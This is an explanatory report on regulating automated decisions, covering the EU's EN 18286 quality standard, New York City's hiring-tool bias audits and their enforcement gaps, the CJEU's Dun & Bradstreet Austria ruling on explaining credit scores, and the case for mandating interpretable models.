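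The first harmonised standard under the Act covers quality management, the first of the provider's three steps. The European standards bodies adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It became applicable on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider that follows a standard cited in the Journal gets a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who disagrees has to show where the provider falls short.

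The presumption extends only to what the standard covers. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard specifies how AI providers in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. That means procedures, such as those for approving releases and handling complaints. A lender could follow all of them and still refuse loans to the wrong people. The standards that deal more directly with the model were less advanced. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation, and that drafts on bias and data quality were due to follow in September. The logging standard may matter more to an auditor than the one on quality management, because following procedures well doesn't make up for missing log entries.

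### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote in the city to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

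The law's metric is the impact ratio:

$\text{impact ratio} = \dfrac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and a hiring tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

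For tools that score candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide disparities in how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

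Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the calculation leaves them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If $s$ of the $n$ known applicants in a group were selected and $x$ applicants are unknown, and all of the unknown ones belong to that group, its true selection rate lies between

$\dfrac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \dfrac{s+x}{n+x}$

With 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate in the example could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. Dividing by the men's 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so readers can conclude very little from the published 0.8.

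Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate bounds on the impact ratios, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the unknown applicants all belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

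The quality of the data was a larger problem. An auditor can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there are too few records, the auditor may use invented test data, and in some audits the applicants' scores came from a random number function. Random scores give every large group a ratio close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or what access the auditor gets.

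### Employers who decide whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 began. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of these employers with no posted audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, and one gives its score 50% of the weight and an interview 30% while the other reverses those figures, only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and doesn't have to publish that decision. An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may not use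 such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The study calls this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers with bad results also have the strongest reasons to stay outside the law's scope. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the fine. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. That incentive may partly explain why 96% of the ratios in the study's reports were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because one audit reports many ratios, but both come from employers that chose to publish.

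The state comptroller then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and in December 2025 called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. When they made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

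DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance from an agency that waits for complaints and rarely receives them. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It declined to look for violations on its own initiative, to find out why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* had suggested that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that DCWP does have this power, and DCWP cited a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

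Resources for enforcement have since improved. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. However, DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no change to the rules on Local Law 144. The definition that lets employers exclude themselves will therefore probably stay, and more inspectors can do little about an employer that lawfully avoids the requirements by giving its tool slightly less weight in decisions.

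Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, partly because some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. An archive would preserve audits but wouldn't reveal which ones are missing. To find those, the city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool to score or select candidates. Failing to file would itself be a violation, and a false statement would be easier to prove than a wrong judgement about weights.

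### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a refused phone contract

An audit of group averages can't show why a particular candidate was rejected. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to an automated decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much a company had to reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this question in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

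A mobile operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She went to the Austrian data protection authority to ask for the logic behind the assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet withheld some of it as a trade secret.

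The CJEU had already settled that the right applied to the agency in the SCHUFA case of 2023. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains, the court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The agency therefore has to explain the logic, which it knows. Without this ruling, the agency could have argued that it only calculated a score and that the operator made the decision, while the operator could have replied that it didn't know how the score worked.

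An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't. But the parties still disagreed about what the company had to hand over, so CK had to go to court again to enforce the decision. The Administrative Court of Vienna put its questions to the CJEU in February 2022 (CJEU, 2025).

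The Vienna court had a demanding standard in mind. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from a Swiss centre for banking law, lists what it thought CK should receive at a minimum:

- the data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value

It also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores that other people had received under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With such a list, she could have checked whether the company treated her like everyone else, a check closer to an audit than to an explanation. The list would also have exposed information about other people's finances.

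The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. She has to be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and CDBF cites the proposal by Wachter and colleagues as a good way to comply.

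The information must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm is not enough. The purpose of the right is to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it, and a formula may not help her do either. If the lender sent the loan applicant with the 27% probability of default the formula $z = -3.0 + 4.0\,d + 0.8\,m - 0.1\,y$, the account would be complete and accurate, but she might not realise that $m$ stood for a missed payment. If the lender told her that it had counted one missed payment and would have approved her without it, she could reply that the payment wasn't hers. The gap between disclosing a model and explaining its decision is much wider for a neural network with several million weights.

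The words "actually applied" may prove just as important. If a company's explanation is clear and plausible but doesn't match what its model computed, the company hasn't described the procedure actually applied. The ruling doesn't specify how a court should test this. The simplest check would be to ask the company to rerun the case with the change it described.

The CJEU also ruled that a company can't refuse to give an explanation just because it believes this would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. This seems a sensible compromise, since a judge can look at a formula without the company's competitors seeing it, though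 the judge also has to understand it. Arthur Cox advises companies to prepare a simple explanation in advance, which may let them avoid disclosing technical details at all.

The ruling didn't end CK's case, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Three years after the referral, she still needed a decision from the court in Vienna about a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would go to this trouble, so the right depends heavily on regulators and on companies that comply without a lawsuit.

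### Article 86 and American refusal letters

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems on the Act's list, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Because it depends on the high-risk category, it will probably have little effect before the postponed rules begin in December 2027. CDBF expects that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help courts interpret it.

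The GDPR's right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender could argue that it does not apply because a loan officer made the decision. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, but only if the system counts as AI, which is doubtful for a logistic regression. Someone turned down by an official who relied on a simple formula may therefore have neither right. A 2023 EU directive fills this gap for consumer loans, but jobseekers have no equivalent. Under the directive's rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can demand an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing.

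Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether the lender uses a scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer's judgement. Writing that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex model doesn't excuse them from giving accurate reasons. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, but only Congress can repeal the Act that imposes the duty.

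The American letter reaches far more people than a right that each person has to invoke and may have to litigate, but it usually gives much less information. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a reason can be as short as "length of employment". The loan applicant could receive that phrase without learning that eight years would have been enough. The lender's choice of comparison can also change which reason comes first. A better letter would combine the two systems by arriving without a request, listing the facts used with their values, and stating at least one change that would have reversed the decision.

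### Whether to allow only interpretable models

Lawmakers could avoid much of this trouble by allowing only interpretable models to decide certain cases, in line with Rudin's argument about high-stakes decisions. She has also proposed a softer rule that would ban opaque models only where an interpretable one performs equally well.

An inspector can check compliance with the strict rule before the model is used to judge anyone, which is a clear advantage over the other requirements. New York's auditors need data on hundreds of real applicants whose race and sex they know, whereas an inspector checking whether a lender uses a ten-line scorecard needs only the scorecard and proof that the lender is using it. The strict rule also makes it easy to give exact reasons for decisions. Someone reading the model may notice a bad rule in it that no test triggered, such as one that penalises people for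 moving out of a women's shelter.

But the law would have to define "interpretable". A list of permitted model types could admit a decision tree with 10,000 branches. A limit on size would exclude that tree but might also exclude some useful additive models. It might be better to test what people can do with the model, for instance by requiring that a trained caseworker be able to reproduce any decision by hand in fifteen minutes, using the published points or curves.

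Evasion is harder to prevent. A lender could use a scorecard with ten readable lines, one of which awards up to 300 points for a vendor's "reliability index" that comes from a neural network. The rule would therefore have to cover the scorecard's inputs. Banning every input from an opaque model would be too broad, since it would also exclude the software that reads payslips. A workable rule might let such models supply facts that the applicant can check against a document, such as her income, but not judgements about her.

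A law that requires readable models can harm people if those models are less accurate. Suppose 10,000 applicants would repay, and at the same default rate a readable model refuses 1,500 of them and an opaque one 1,300. Requiring the readable model would deny loans to 200 more of them so that everyone else can read the reasons. On noisy data the difference in accuracy may be close to zero, and then this objection doesn't apply. For medical images it may be large, and a patient with a missed tumour gains nothing from a readable model. Applicants also don't need a readable model to correct a false fact, since the lender can rerun an opaque one with the right data.

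Amsterdam's Smart Check is the best evidence that readability isn't enough. It would probably have satisfied the rule, but the city found the model's bias by measuring results and couldn't have found it from the curves alone. A ban on opaque models could also push decisions back to caseworkers, whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

On balance, the strict rule is most defensible where the state imposes a burden on people who can't go elsewhere, as in welfare investigations or bail, and where the data are tabular and noisy. There, it should supplement outcome audits. For private lending, the softer version seems better because it lets a lender prove that an opaque model is worth its disadvantages.

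The softer version has its own weakness because someone has to build the readable competitor, and a vendor that wants to sell an opaque model has an incentive to build a poor one. A regulator could instead hold back a set of past cases and let any outside team submit a readable model for testing. The regulator would also need to decide in advance how large a difference in accuracy counts. If two equally accurate models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 test cases, chance alone will make one look at least half a percentage point more accurate about one time in nine.
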